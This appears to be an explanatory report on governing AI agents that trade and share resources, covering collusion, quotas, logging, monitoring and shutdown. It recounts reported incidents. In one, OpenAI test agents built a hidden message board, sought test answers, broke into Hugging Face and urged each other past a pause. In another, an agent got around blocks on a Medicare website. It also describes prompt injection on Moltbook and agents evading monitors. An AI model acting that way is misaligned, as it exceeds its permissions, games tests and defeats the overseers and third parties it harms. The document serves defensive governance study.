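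Algorithmic pricing doesn't necessarily lead to collusion. The 2025 study *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* let people choose whether an algorithm would set their prices. Many chose the algorithm, but the study found only limited evidence that this encouraged collusion. Experiments in which software sets every seller's prices may therefore exaggerate the risk of collusion in markets where people can still choose whether to use it.

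### Why a written ban is not enough

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether firms can prevent collusion by telling their agents not to collude. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products, and collusion meant dividing the market so that each firm dominated one product. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each set of rules and graded the outcome from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

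| Rules | Average grade | Runs graded 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 71% |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | 3.0 | 69% |
| Monitoring with penalties | 1.8 | 24% |

In the version with penalties, a program monitored how much each firm produced. It could issue a warning, fine a firm 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, or suspend it from the market. A firm could reduce its penalties by competing again. Severe collusion occurred in 5.6 percent of these runs, compared with half of the runs without rules.

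The program looked for market division using largely the same measures that the researchers used to grade the outcome. Firms that learned to keep those measures low would have earned a good grade even if customers paid just as much, which is a reason to doubt the size of the improvement. This doubt doesn't make the written ban look more effective, since the ban hardly changed the grade.

### When everyone uses a little too much

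Shared resources cause a different problem, because overuse eventually hurts the users themselves. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents with a daily allowance of credits for an online service. Each agent uses the service whenever it helps with its own task, so the credits run out early and all the work stops.

The same thing can happen between firms. Suppose ten furniture makers share 1,000 price searches a day on the timber exchange. For each firm, the first 80 searches save $2 each, and every further search saves 50 cents. If each firm's agent stops at 100 searches, each firm saves $170 and the group saves $1,700.

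An agent that makes 250 searches saves its owner another $75. If only one agent does this, the other nine can still make 83 searches each and lose little. But all ten have the same reason to do it, and if they all try, the four fastest use up the 1,000 searches and save their owners $245 each, while the other six firms save nothing. The group's total savings fall from $1,700 to $980. As with the oak, no firm can prevent this by holding back.

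Overuse does more harm when a resource has to regrow, because it also leaves less for later. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which agents shared resources such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the agents usually exhausted the resource quickly, even though they could have sustained it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) sets up a similar test in which four agents draw on a shared reserve of electricity. Each has to keep its own supply running, but none is told to preserve the reserve. The study treats the resulting overuse as self-defeating.

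People have long faced such failures and found remedies for them. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared resources successfully. Reid and colleagues take three conditions from her work: someone monitors use, the community can enforce its quotas, and penalties start small and grow with repeated violations. Small first penalties suit agents particularly well because an agent that breaks a quota may just be stuck in a loop, in which case its owner needs a warning and a chance to fix it.

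Agents may be able to write some of these rules themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (2026), agents in a simulated fishery proposed rules and voted on them, and software then carried out the rules. When fish were plentiful, this raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to support everyone, it brought no advantage.

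### Quotas, prices, delays and automatic pauses

The timber exchange could protect its 1,000 searches in several ways.

| Measure | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | Each firm gets 100 searches a day | A firm that needs 150 can't use another firm's spare 50 |
| Price | Each search costs 60 cents, so agents stop after the 80 searches that save $2 | The exchange has to guess the right price, and richer firms can outspend others |
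| Delay | Each firm can search once every six minutes, or 100 times in ten hours | Urgent searches wait as long as trivial ones |
| Automatic pause | After 500 searches, the exchange serves only firms that have made fewer than 80 | Agents that expect the pause may rush to search before it |

A quota is the simplest choice when firms have similar needs. It has to apply to each firm rather than each agent, or a firm could double its share by starting a second agent.

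Prices work better when needs differ, because a firm with an important job can pay for more. Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency, so that rich firms can't buy everything. They acknowledge that more capable agents might still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would have no say.

Delays are most useful when the danger comes from agents reacting to one another. If thousands of customers' agents switch insurers within seconds of a price change, a delay gives the insurers time to respond sensibly. Delays help less with a fixed supply, which can run out even if agents use it slowly.

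Automatic pauses are a last resort because they also stop harmless transactions. Stock exchanges use them to interrupt sudden crashes. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value. An exchange for agents could slow all trading first and halt it only if that failed.

Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact conditions that trigger a pause, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But a firm can't check whether an exchange has applied a secret rule fairly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead published the penalties in advance. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rule and its consequences, keep the precise threshold secret and let an outside auditor see it.

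### Who can enforce the rules

The firms that share the searches all lose when the searches run out, so they have a good reason to enforce a quota, but the mills have no such reason to enforce a rule against high prices. If the mills write the rules, they can use the same tools to raise prices. A cap on how much oak each buyer may reserve leaves some for other buyers, but mills could create a shortage by capping how many boards each of them may sell. They could also ban "disruptive" price cuts and present the ban as a standard of conduct. Buyers therefore need a say in the rules, and should check who will pay for each one.

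Reid and colleagues accept that firms profit when their agents collude. They recommend that the shared framework require firms to monitor their agents, and that the marketplace watch for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved. A marketplace can do this because it sees every price, but it may not want to.

Suppose the timber exchange takes a 10 percent commission. It earns $150 when 100 boards sell for $15 each, and $110 when they sell for $11. The exchange gains from high prices as long as the buyers stay. If buyers could easily move to another exchange, it would have a reason to keep prices down. A fixed fee per board would remove the conflict of interest.

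An exchange that sells its own oak has a stronger conflict of interest. It gains when rival mills charge more, it can see their orders, and it could suspend a rival for pricing practices that its own agent also uses. Reid and colleagues leave this conflict unresolved because their study doesn't cover market failures, so they treat a platform's own agents as ordinary participants. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents, harming consumers without any agreement, and a platform that profits in this way is unlikely to judge sellers impartially.

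Such an exchange can still count reservations and apply quotas, because outsiders can easily check the results. But it shouldn't be the only one to decide whether a competitor has colluded. An independent body could make that decision, with access to data from the exchange's own agent as well. This would cost money, so a small exchange might find it simpler not to sell oak.

Even an independent enforcer would struggle to decide whom to punish. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini sellers started with the highest price, but Claude and DeepSeek sellers undercut them slightly and earned more. A fine for leading prices upwards would therefore fall on a seller that gained relatively little from doing so, while one based on profit would fall most heavily on sellers that had charged less.

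Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing software in simulated markets before firms use it, and flag software that punishes rivals for cutting prices. These tests would have to cover many combinations of models, because Lee's models behaved very differently depending on which other models they interacted with. Clark and Ershov also warn that if competitors all use the same product, its supplier could become a hub that passes information between them. An enforcer should therefore know who supplies each seller's agent. Competition law limits what an authority can do about high prices that arise without an agreement.

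An exchange could avoid some of these difficulties by changing the market instead of trying to work out who is at fault. If it let each mill change its price only once a day, a mill that cut its price to $14 would again earn $400 on the first day instead of $220. That would make price cuts more tempting, though perhaps not enough to bring prices down. Lee's sellers also kept the benefit of a price cut for a full round before anyone could respond, and many still held their prices near the monopoly level.

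## Shared records, monitoring and the power to stop agents

A timber exchange can't enforce a reservation limit unless it can find out what the agents did, and it may have to stop them before they do more damage. This requires logging what happened, attributing outcomes to the agents that caused them and the principals behind those agents, monitoring activity early enough to respond, and intervening to pause, restrict or shut down an agent.

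An organisation can have records without traceability, traceability without monitoring, or monitoring without the power to stop an agent. If five buying agents share one password, the exchange can log every order without knowing which agent placed it. If each agent has its own key, the exchange can trace every order to an agent, but nobody may check the log until a customer complains two months later. An employee who watches orders as they arrive may see an agent buying ten times the oak it needs but have no authority to suspend it.

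### What OpenAI and Hugging Face could each see

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident that August. It had been testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. They turned an internal service for downloading software into a message board and shared what they learned. They also reached the internet and looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face.

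| Date in 2026 | Who noticed something | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The information did not reach the leaders who needed it in July |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to agents in a security test that were using a message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
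| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Signs that someone had taken control of the download service | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the service's maker the next day; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its own systems, which had taken place mainly from 11 to 13 July | Announced it publicly |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI, then both companies | A new internal alert, then evidence that connected it to the intrusion | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

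OpenAI owned all the agents, could have stopped them at any time, and had logs and monitoring that produced alerts. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although two groups of their colleagues had already seen it. Rebuilding the service incidentally erased the board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

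Tracing actions to individual agents was also harder than necessary because many of the test runs used the same credential for the download service.

Hugging Face could see the damage but could not switch off the agents. It could only close the gaps they had used and replace stolen credentials. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July.

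On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in someone else's online account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. From these matches, the companies could see that they were probably investigating the same incident.

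### Two complete logs and one dispute

OpenAI and Hugging Face had distinctive evidence to compare, but ordinary disputes between firms may leave much less. Suppose the mill lets buyers cancel an order until noon. The furniture maker's log shows that its agent cancelled at 11:58, but the mill's log shows the cancellation at 12:03, so the mill charges for the boards.

The message may have taken five minutes to arrive, the mill's clock may be five minutes fast, or someone at the mill may have changed the entry. The furniture maker's log can't show which of these happened, even if it contains every message and every step of the agent's reasoning, because it doesn't record what happened at the mill. Similarly, the mill can't tell from its own log when the message left.

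The remedy starts with a common identifier for each purchase. The buying agent generates a random number, and every agent that works on the purchase, including the haulier's, copies that number into its messages and log entries. A2A already numbers tasks, but one purchase can involve several tasks at several firms, so it needs its own number. An investigator can then collect all the entries for a purchase without guessing from times and amounts which ones belong to it.

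Each agent should also sign what it sends and return a signed receipt for what it receives. The receipt contains a fingerprint of the message and the time it arrived. If the furniture maker's agent has no receipt by 11:59, it can try again or alert a person before the deadline. But the mill's receipt shows the time on the mill's clock, which may be wrong. If messages pass through the exchange, it can add its own time stamp so that both firms can rely on the same clock. The agreement also has to specify whether a cancellation takes effect when the buyer sends it or when the mill receives it.

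A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true. If the mill's agent signs a statement that it cut the boards at 12:01, the mill will find it hard to deny making the statement, but it may not have cut the boards. A signature also can't show whether a thief had the key or whether the firm has handed over all its records. Numbering the receipts in sequence helps reveal missing records, because a jump from 41 to 43 is easy to spot.

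### Storage that shows tampering

The firms also need a way to tell whether anyone has changed a log entry after it was written. A common method is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous entry. Fingerprint 51 is calculated from entry 51 and fingerprint 50, so changing entry 50 changes fingerprint 50 and every later one.

The mill could still rewrite the entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints. To make such changes detectable, it can send its latest fingerprint to the exchange at half past every hour. If the mill changes an entry's time from 11:58 to 12:03 at 15:00, its log will no longer match the fingerprint it sent at 12:30. If it makes the change at 12:05, before the next fingerprint is due, nobody will notice, so valuable transactions justify shorter intervals. The method also can't detect an entry that was false from the start.

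Firms should keep these logs where their agents can't reach them, because a log is poor evidence if the agent under investigation controls the machine that stores it. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the service that carried their messages. When OpenAI took that service offline on 5 July, it preserved the service's storage. This is good practice because an emergency repair can easily destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

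### Trade secrets and personal data

Companies have good reasons not to show their logs to one another. The buying agent's log contains the furniture maker's budget, its other suppliers and perhaps its plans for a new table. An insurer's log may include a customer's medical history. A central store of everyone's complete logs would make investigations easier, but a single theft would expose all this information.

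Firms can share records without pooling their full logs. Each firm can keep its own log and send the exchange only purchase numbers, times and fingerprints of its log entries. If a dispute arises, both firms give an arbitrator their entries for that purchase to check against the fingerprints, and keep the rest of their logs private.

If an entry contains only a price, a competitor could discover it by calculating the fingerprint of every likely price and looking for a match. Firms can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before fingerprinting it. They can also keep personal details in a separate file and put only a fingerprint of the file in the log. They can then delete the details when they no longer need them, without breaking the chain.

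These measures only partly answer the objection. The exchange still learns who trades with whom and how often, which may be sensitive in a small market. An arbitrator sees more, and the firms must trust the arbitrator to keep it confidential. The firms should agree in advance who may open which entries, for what reason and for how long. Otherwise they will have to negotiate access during an emergency, when at least one of them may have something to hide.

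### Monitoring the whole group

Monitoring has to cover what agents do together as well as what each does alone. In the oak shortage, each agent's record looked normal, and only the exchange could have detected that the oak was running out. An exchange can watch for totals that approach the supply, many agents doing the same thing at once, and agents communicating through channels that nobody set up.

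A monitor that only counts messages between agents can miss a rise in serious violations. OpenAI's review of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

OpenAI also found that, in the security test that led to the break-in, 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were ones that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those unsolved tasks made up 198 of the test's 898. Many agents getting stuck on tasks that may be impossible could be a useful warning sign, but someone reading one agent's log at a time would probably miss it.

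Agents in a group won't necessarily police each other. Anderson, writing in late August, knew of no evidence that any of the agents had tried to report or stop the others. In OpenAI's account, one agent paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, but another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

OpenAI knows about that hesitation because it can read its models' written reasoning, which Hugging Face could not do. The operator of an exchange used by several firms would also see the agents' messages and actions but not their reasoning. Each owner therefore has to monitor its own agents' reasoning and pass on warnings, while the operator monitors the traffic between agents. Reid and colleagues caution that some oversight techniques depend on features of current models that may not last, so even owners may not always be able to read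 their agents' reasoning.

Agents can also meet on services that neither their owners nor the exchange controls. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 agents coordinated through public code repositories. The operator of the repositories may then hold the most useful record, though it has no reason to know that a test is under way.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, and catching the same behaviour again is easier than catching new behaviour.

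### Whether reviewers can keep up

Reviewers may get more alerts than they can read. Suppose the exchange handles 10,000 transactions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor catches nine of the ten, but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers get about 109 alerts a day, and only about one in twelve is real. Checking them all takes about 18 hours at ten minutes each.

The exchange could hire more people, but agents can increase their activity faster than it can recruit. It could group alerts about the same agent, deal with irreversible actions first and check only a sample of the rest. Each choice means some harmful transactions will wait or go unnoticed, so the exchange should decide which ones it can tolerate.

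Another language model could read the alerts first. Anderson recommends a different model from the one being monitored, ideally from a different family, because copies of the same model can go wrong together. If developers train agents against such a monitor, the agents may learn to hide bad behaviour from it, so fewer alerts wouldn't necessarily mean better behaviour.

The objection still stands, but this suggests a different job for reviewers. They can decide whether a temporary hold should continue, rather than approve each transaction. The software then has to place the hold before they review it.

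### Testing together before launch

The furniture maker and the mill can find some of these problems before any money is at stake by testing their agents in a copy of the exchange, with simulated oak and payments. Each uses the agent it intends to deploy, with its real instructions and permissions. They start with normal orders, then deliberately lose a cancellation, send an order twice, revoke a grant in the middle of a purchase and have one agent stop answering.

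The two firms should also test the stop. One firm pauses its agent halfway through an order, and both measure how long the last sub-agent takes to stop. They then compare their logs. If the furniture maker's log shows a cancelled order and the mill's shows boards on a lorry, they have found a problem that would have done much more damage in production. They need to repeat the test when either firm changes its model.

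Two firms testing alone won't find problems like the oak shortage, which arise only when there are many buyers. The exchange could run tests for everyone and make participation a condition of entry.

Test results depend heavily on the set-up. In a test that OpenAI created after the incident, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software from its products. Firms that want to know how their agents will behave together should therefore test them with the safeguards they will use.

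A test also needs its own monitoring and a way to stop the agents. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated, and Hugging Face had never agreed to take part.

### Who may stop what

Each firm should be able to stop its own agent at any time, and to stop dealing with another firm's agent. The exchange can also hold all orders from one agent or close the market. It can't switch off an agent that runs on the furniture maker's computers, so it also needs a person at each firm who can switch off that firm's agent and can be reached at night.

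Stopping an agent can be difficult even for its owner. After 20 July, OpenAI began shutting down the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity, along with related versions. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work by these models had stopped, but they later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A firm needs a current list of its agents and their copies before an emergency so that it can tell when it has stopped them all.

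Stopping an agent quickly limits any harm it is doing, but delays useful work if it is functioning properly. Suppose an alert suggests that the boards agent is malfunctioning and wasting $450 a minute. Pausing it would cost the furniture maker $9 a minute in delayed work. The pause is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 2 percent chance of being real (9 divided by 450). If one alert in twelve is real, or about 8 percent, the exchange should pause the agent first and investigate afterwards.

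Closing the whole exchange might cost its users $900 a minute. The agent wastes only half that, so closing the exchange would cost too much even if the alert were certainly real. The better the exchange can attribute activity to a particular agent, the more often it can stop that agent alone, which costs less.

This calculation leaves out some of the harm from a wrongful stop. A paused agent may already have paid for oak but not arranged to collect it. If an agent orders medicine for a hospital, a delay could hurt patients. A mill could also report a rival's agent on the busiest day of the year, only to delay the rival's sales. The agreement should therefore let agents finish steps that are dangerous to leave half done, and make anyone who reports in bad faith pay for the losses.

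The first hold should also be short. The exchange could automatically pause an agent for 30 minutes. A named person with no stake in the sale would then have to extend or lift the hold. That person should record the reason so that the agent's owner can challenge it.

OpenAI has adopted a similar time limit for its own tests. It now expects staff to pause the activity if an alert is severe enough to page them and they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. This rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, because staff had already traced the suspicious activity to the agents. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds. But 30 minutes is a long time for a fast agent. At $450 a minute, the boards agent would waste $13,500 in that time, so an automatic hold should come before human review.

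### The Medicare breach and the 83 days before a warning

An organisation can't investigate or stop an agent it doesn't know about, so it often depends on a warning from the agent's owner. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The incident involved only one agent, but it shows what can happen when a company's agent harms an organisation that the company has no agreement with.

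At a *Press conference* (2026) on 24 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The agent met repeated blocks and found a way around them. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Investigators had found no evidence that it had obtained anyone's personal information.

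Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the security team had documented it.

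The email arrived at 2.42 am, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found it about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and reported it that day to the national cyber security centre. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI had records of the agent's actions from the start and could have ended the run, but it discovered the breach only by going back through old runs. Services Australia controlled the website and could have taken it offline, but its response began with the email. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July, the government did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had already broken into one of its own websites.

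In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

OpenAI had told Hugging Face much sooner, on the same day it found evidence of a connection. Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion and was in contact with OpenAI, while nobody at Services Australia was asking questions, which may explain the difference. An organisation that hasn't noticed a breach needs a prompt warning even more than one that has, but it doesn't know to ask for one.

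### What a useful warning contains

Firms should exchange emergency contacts before connecting their agents to each other's, and check from time to time that someone answers. The sender of a warning should keep trying until a person confirms receipt. Services Australia checks its inbox daily, which may be adequate for routine tips but is too slow when an intruding agent could still be active.

A firm should send a first warning once it has good reason to suspect that its agent has affected someone else. The warning can be short, stating which agent was involved, when it acted, which systems it reached, whether it has stopped and whom to call. It should also ask the recipient to preserve its logs. The firm can send a fuller report when it knows more.

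OpenAI's email to Services Australia included useful facts, an offer of evidence and a description of what the agent had read. But it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", which could easily sound like a routine tip about a weakness in the website. A warning should make clear at the top that an agent has already gained access.

Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, and an organisation that gets too many may start ignoring them. Organisations can reduce this risk by agreeing on what counts as an incident and stating when a warning is only a suspicion. They could report minor problems, such as a duplicate order that both sides caught, in a monthly summary.

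Deadlines help only if organisations keep them. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency had known about 117 of them (71 percent) for at least 50 days before reporting them. Those reports concerned personal data and went to a regulator, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's email. But the delays are a reason for firms to put a named person in charge of sending warnings, and to practise sending one during the joint tests.

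## Open networks where no one is in charge

Services Australia learned whose agent had entered its website because OpenAI kept records and eventually sent an email. On an open network, an agent's owner may keep no records, use a false name or not intend to contact anyone. Firms that send agents there have to operate without an agreement that binds everyone their agents deal with.

### What an open network lacks

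Suppose the furniture maker's buying agent leaves the timber exchange and looks for oak on the open web. It finds another agent offering boards at half the usual price. The two owners haven't agreed to any common terms, so they have no rules that define a cancellation, forbid lying or name an arbitrator. The selling agent may show a credential, but the furniture maker has no reason to trust whoever issued it. If the selling agent is fraudulent and 200 copies of it are running, nobody has the power to stop them all.

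Reid and colleagues explain why these gaps are hard to fill. A company that hosts agents can issue identities to its own customers' agents, but nobody does this for people who run agents at home, and no company would gain much by doing so. A stock exchange can halt trading in its own market, but agents work across many sites and registries, so halting them would require several operators to act together. Nobody has brought the operators together to plan this, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt.

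An agent on an open network also struggles to tell a confused counterparty from a hostile one. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies. Agents playing the hidden enemies won 70 percent of games, whereas the two sides win about equally often when competent humans play. In another experiment they cite, adding one persuasive adversary to a group debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Newer models may be harder to fool but also better at deceiving.

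### Restrict the agent or help to build the rules

Reid and colleagues describe two ways for a firm to operate under these conditions. One is to restrict its own agent, as the insurer could with its service agent, so that a hostile counterparty has little to gain. Their examples include Buddy, an agent from the hardware chain Bunnings that helps customers choose products. If such an agent can recommend a drill but can't issue a refund, someone who tricks it might get a bad recommendation but can't get a refund. Restricting the agent doesn't make the network any safer for everyone else.

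The alternative is to let the agent do more and take part in polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in the same domain and none is in charge of the others. One body might issue identities, another might keep records of past conduct, and a third might check the tools that agents use. Joining is voluntary, but to take part an agent must be able to reach these services, find other agents that use them and verify that those agents follow the same standards. The firm that owns the agent can then tell it to deal only through services the firm trusts, and limit how much it risks with any unfamiliar party.

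Parts of such a system exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is assembling a registry that gives agents reputation scores, based on measures such as accuracy and number of incidents. But the scores come from agents' reports about one another, and no operator is responsible for their integrity. A dishonest seller could register 50 agents and have 49 of them praise the other one, which is called a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues add that language models give praise more weight than criticism when they summarise reviews, so even honest reports can produce a misleading score.

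Shared services can also spread harm. Reid and colleagues give the example of a public tool, such as a translator, that many firms' agents use. An attacker alters the tool so that its answers contain hidden instructions, and within hours agents are following them at dozens of firms that have never dealt with one another. The tool's publisher could sign each version, and the registry that lists the tool could withdraw a bad one, but someone has to notice the problem first. That may become harder as agents write more of the tools. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research which found that the share of MCP servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 62 percent a year later.

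### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, which appeared in January 2026, was a forum modelled on Reddit where agents posted, commented and voted. Most of the agents used OpenClaw. According to Tenable, a security company that examined the site, owners gave their agents instruction files, and the agents then checked in every four hours. Private messages required a human's approval, but most other functions did not.

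The forum grew very quickly. On 31 January, Fortune (2026) quoted an observer who put the number of agents at 150,000. Two days later, Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Many of these accounts probably did very little. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) later analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments and found about 185,000 active agents.

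Moltbook's operator could delete posts or close the site, but it could not switch off the agents, which ran on their owners' computers and could visit other sites. In that sense, no one was in charge of the network. It was also unclear who the owners were. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88 agents.

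The *Moltbook Risk Assessment* counted 506 attempts at prompt injection, which means planting instructions for other agents to follow. Frank on Fraud's *AI Agents Built Social Network* attributes the count to researchers at Norway's Simula Research Laboratory and puts it at about 2.6 percent of all content. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* says the count covers Moltbook's first 72 hours, and warns that such instructions can spread through a whole network because each agent's output becomes another agent's input.

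The figure counts attempts and doesn't measure how many agents obeyed. The danger depended largely on what owners had connected to their agents. Fortune (2026) quoted the security researcher Simon Willison, who warned of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent that reads Moltbook has the last two by default. If its owner also lets it read their email, a single post that it obeys could expose those emails.

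Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found an exposed key that let anyone who had it read and change Moltbook's entire production database. Briefly's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network* reports that the database included 1.5 million tokens that agents use to log in. Someone with those tokens could have posted as almost any agent on the site, so a post under an agent's name was poor evidence of what that agent had done.

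A post's popularity was not much better as evidence of what agents would do if left to themselves. The risk assessment found manifestos against humanity with more than 65,000 upvotes, but the researchers also saw no apparent limit on how fast accounts could post, and one person could run many agents. Fortune pointed out that people may have written or prompted some of the most sensational posts.

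Several parties could have reduced the harm, each in a different way.

| Who | What they could have done | What remained beyond their control |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's owner | Kept email, files and money away from any agent that read the site | What other agents posted |
| Moltbook's operator | Secured the database, limited posts and accounts per person, and removed planted instructions | Agents that had already read a harmful post |
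| OpenClaw's developers, and the marketplace for its add-ons | Set safer default permissions and checked add-ons before listing them | Owners who changed the settings |
| Model developers | Trained models to resist planted instructions | Models that owners ran on their own computers |

Owners were in the best position to prevent serious losses, because an agent with no access to private data can't leak any. But many were hobbyists, and part of the site's appeal was letting agents act freely. The operator could have protected every owner at once with fairly ordinary measures, such as securing the database and limiting how much each account could post. Much of what went wrong on Moltbook is therefore evidence of poor security, not proof that open networks can't be governed. Even a well-run site, however, would have had trouble telling whether a hundred agents belonged to one person or to a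 hundred different people.

*Form Without Function* (2026), a study of behaviour on Moltbook, cites a Reuters report of 10 March that Meta had acquired the site. This gave Moltbook a parent company with far more capacity to enforce rules, but agents' owners could still go elsewhere. In October, ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026) described a new forum promoted as an improved alternative. The launch shows how easily someone can open another forum with its own rules, or none, though it isn't evidence that large numbers left Moltbook.

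### Four proposals for governing such networks

The proposals for open networks differ mainly in whether they add services to the existing internet, move agents into separate markets or divide power among institutions. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) favour shared services. They compare training a safer agent to training a driver, and their proposed infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts. One such service is an agent channel, which gives agents their own entrance to a website. If harmful instructions began to spread, the timber exchange could close that entrance and people could still buy oak through the other. The proposal also includes ways to link agents to legal identities, certify their properties, report incidents and undo their actions.

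A trusted intermediary could keep the identity of an agent's owner private and reveal it only when someone had good reason to ask, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. This would let the mill pursue a fraudulent buyer without letting every seller compile a list of the furniture maker's purchases.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues consider separate markets for agents, which they call sandbox economies. The important property is permeability, or how much such a market and the ordinary economy affect each other. Suppose agents paid one another in credits that people could exchange for dollars only through a supervised office. If agents' trading drove the price of a service to absurd levels, the office could suspend exchanges before the losses reached anyone's bank account. But a fully sealed market would be useless, because the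 furniture maker needs real oak in the end.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from the more distant danger that many agents with limited but complementary skills might together become able to do any task that people routinely do, even though no single agent could. They call this a patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence), and worry that nobody would recognise it when it appeared. They propose four layers of defence: the design of the market, the safety of each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. The market would be separate from the open internet. Agents would get outside data only through approved connections, and people would check the agents' outputs before these affected the real world.

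Layered safeguards are stronger when they fail independently. If each of four layers misses one harmful action in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, about one in 10,000 gets past them all. If all four rely on the same language model and miss the same actions, one in ten gets through. Requiring people to check outputs also brings back the problem of overloaded reviewers, so it suits a market with a few consequential transactions better than one with millions of small ones.

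In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) asks who may set and challenge the terms that emerge when many agents deal with one another. Nobody authorises the going prices and conventions that develop across thousands of bargains, even though an owner authorises each bargain. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to each control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them, rather than the single sovereign that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought disorder required. He recommends dividing powers among institutions, as markets do. For the oak trade, this might mean that the exchange could suspend an agent, a separate authority could investigate prices and a court could award compensation.

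Baronchelli's evidence includes a week-long marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. In some runs, people were randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger model got better deals. In two simulated runs, the stronger agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one sold the same bike for $38. Yet people with weaker agents rated their deals as almost exactly as fair as people with stronger agents did. This is a good argument for an institution that can compare many transactions, since people who don't know they got a worse deal won't complain.

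Not every proposal names an operator and explains how to attract members. Where a proposal omits either, the table gives the most likely answer.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Why join | What an agent outside it could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure (Chan and colleagues) | Platforms, certifiers and intermediaries that hold identity records | Better access to websites and to cautious counterparties | Use websites as if it were a person |
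| Separate markets (*Virtual Agent Economies*) | Market operators, with regulators at the point where money enters and leaves | Fairer allocation and some protection from crashes | Trade in the ordinary economy |
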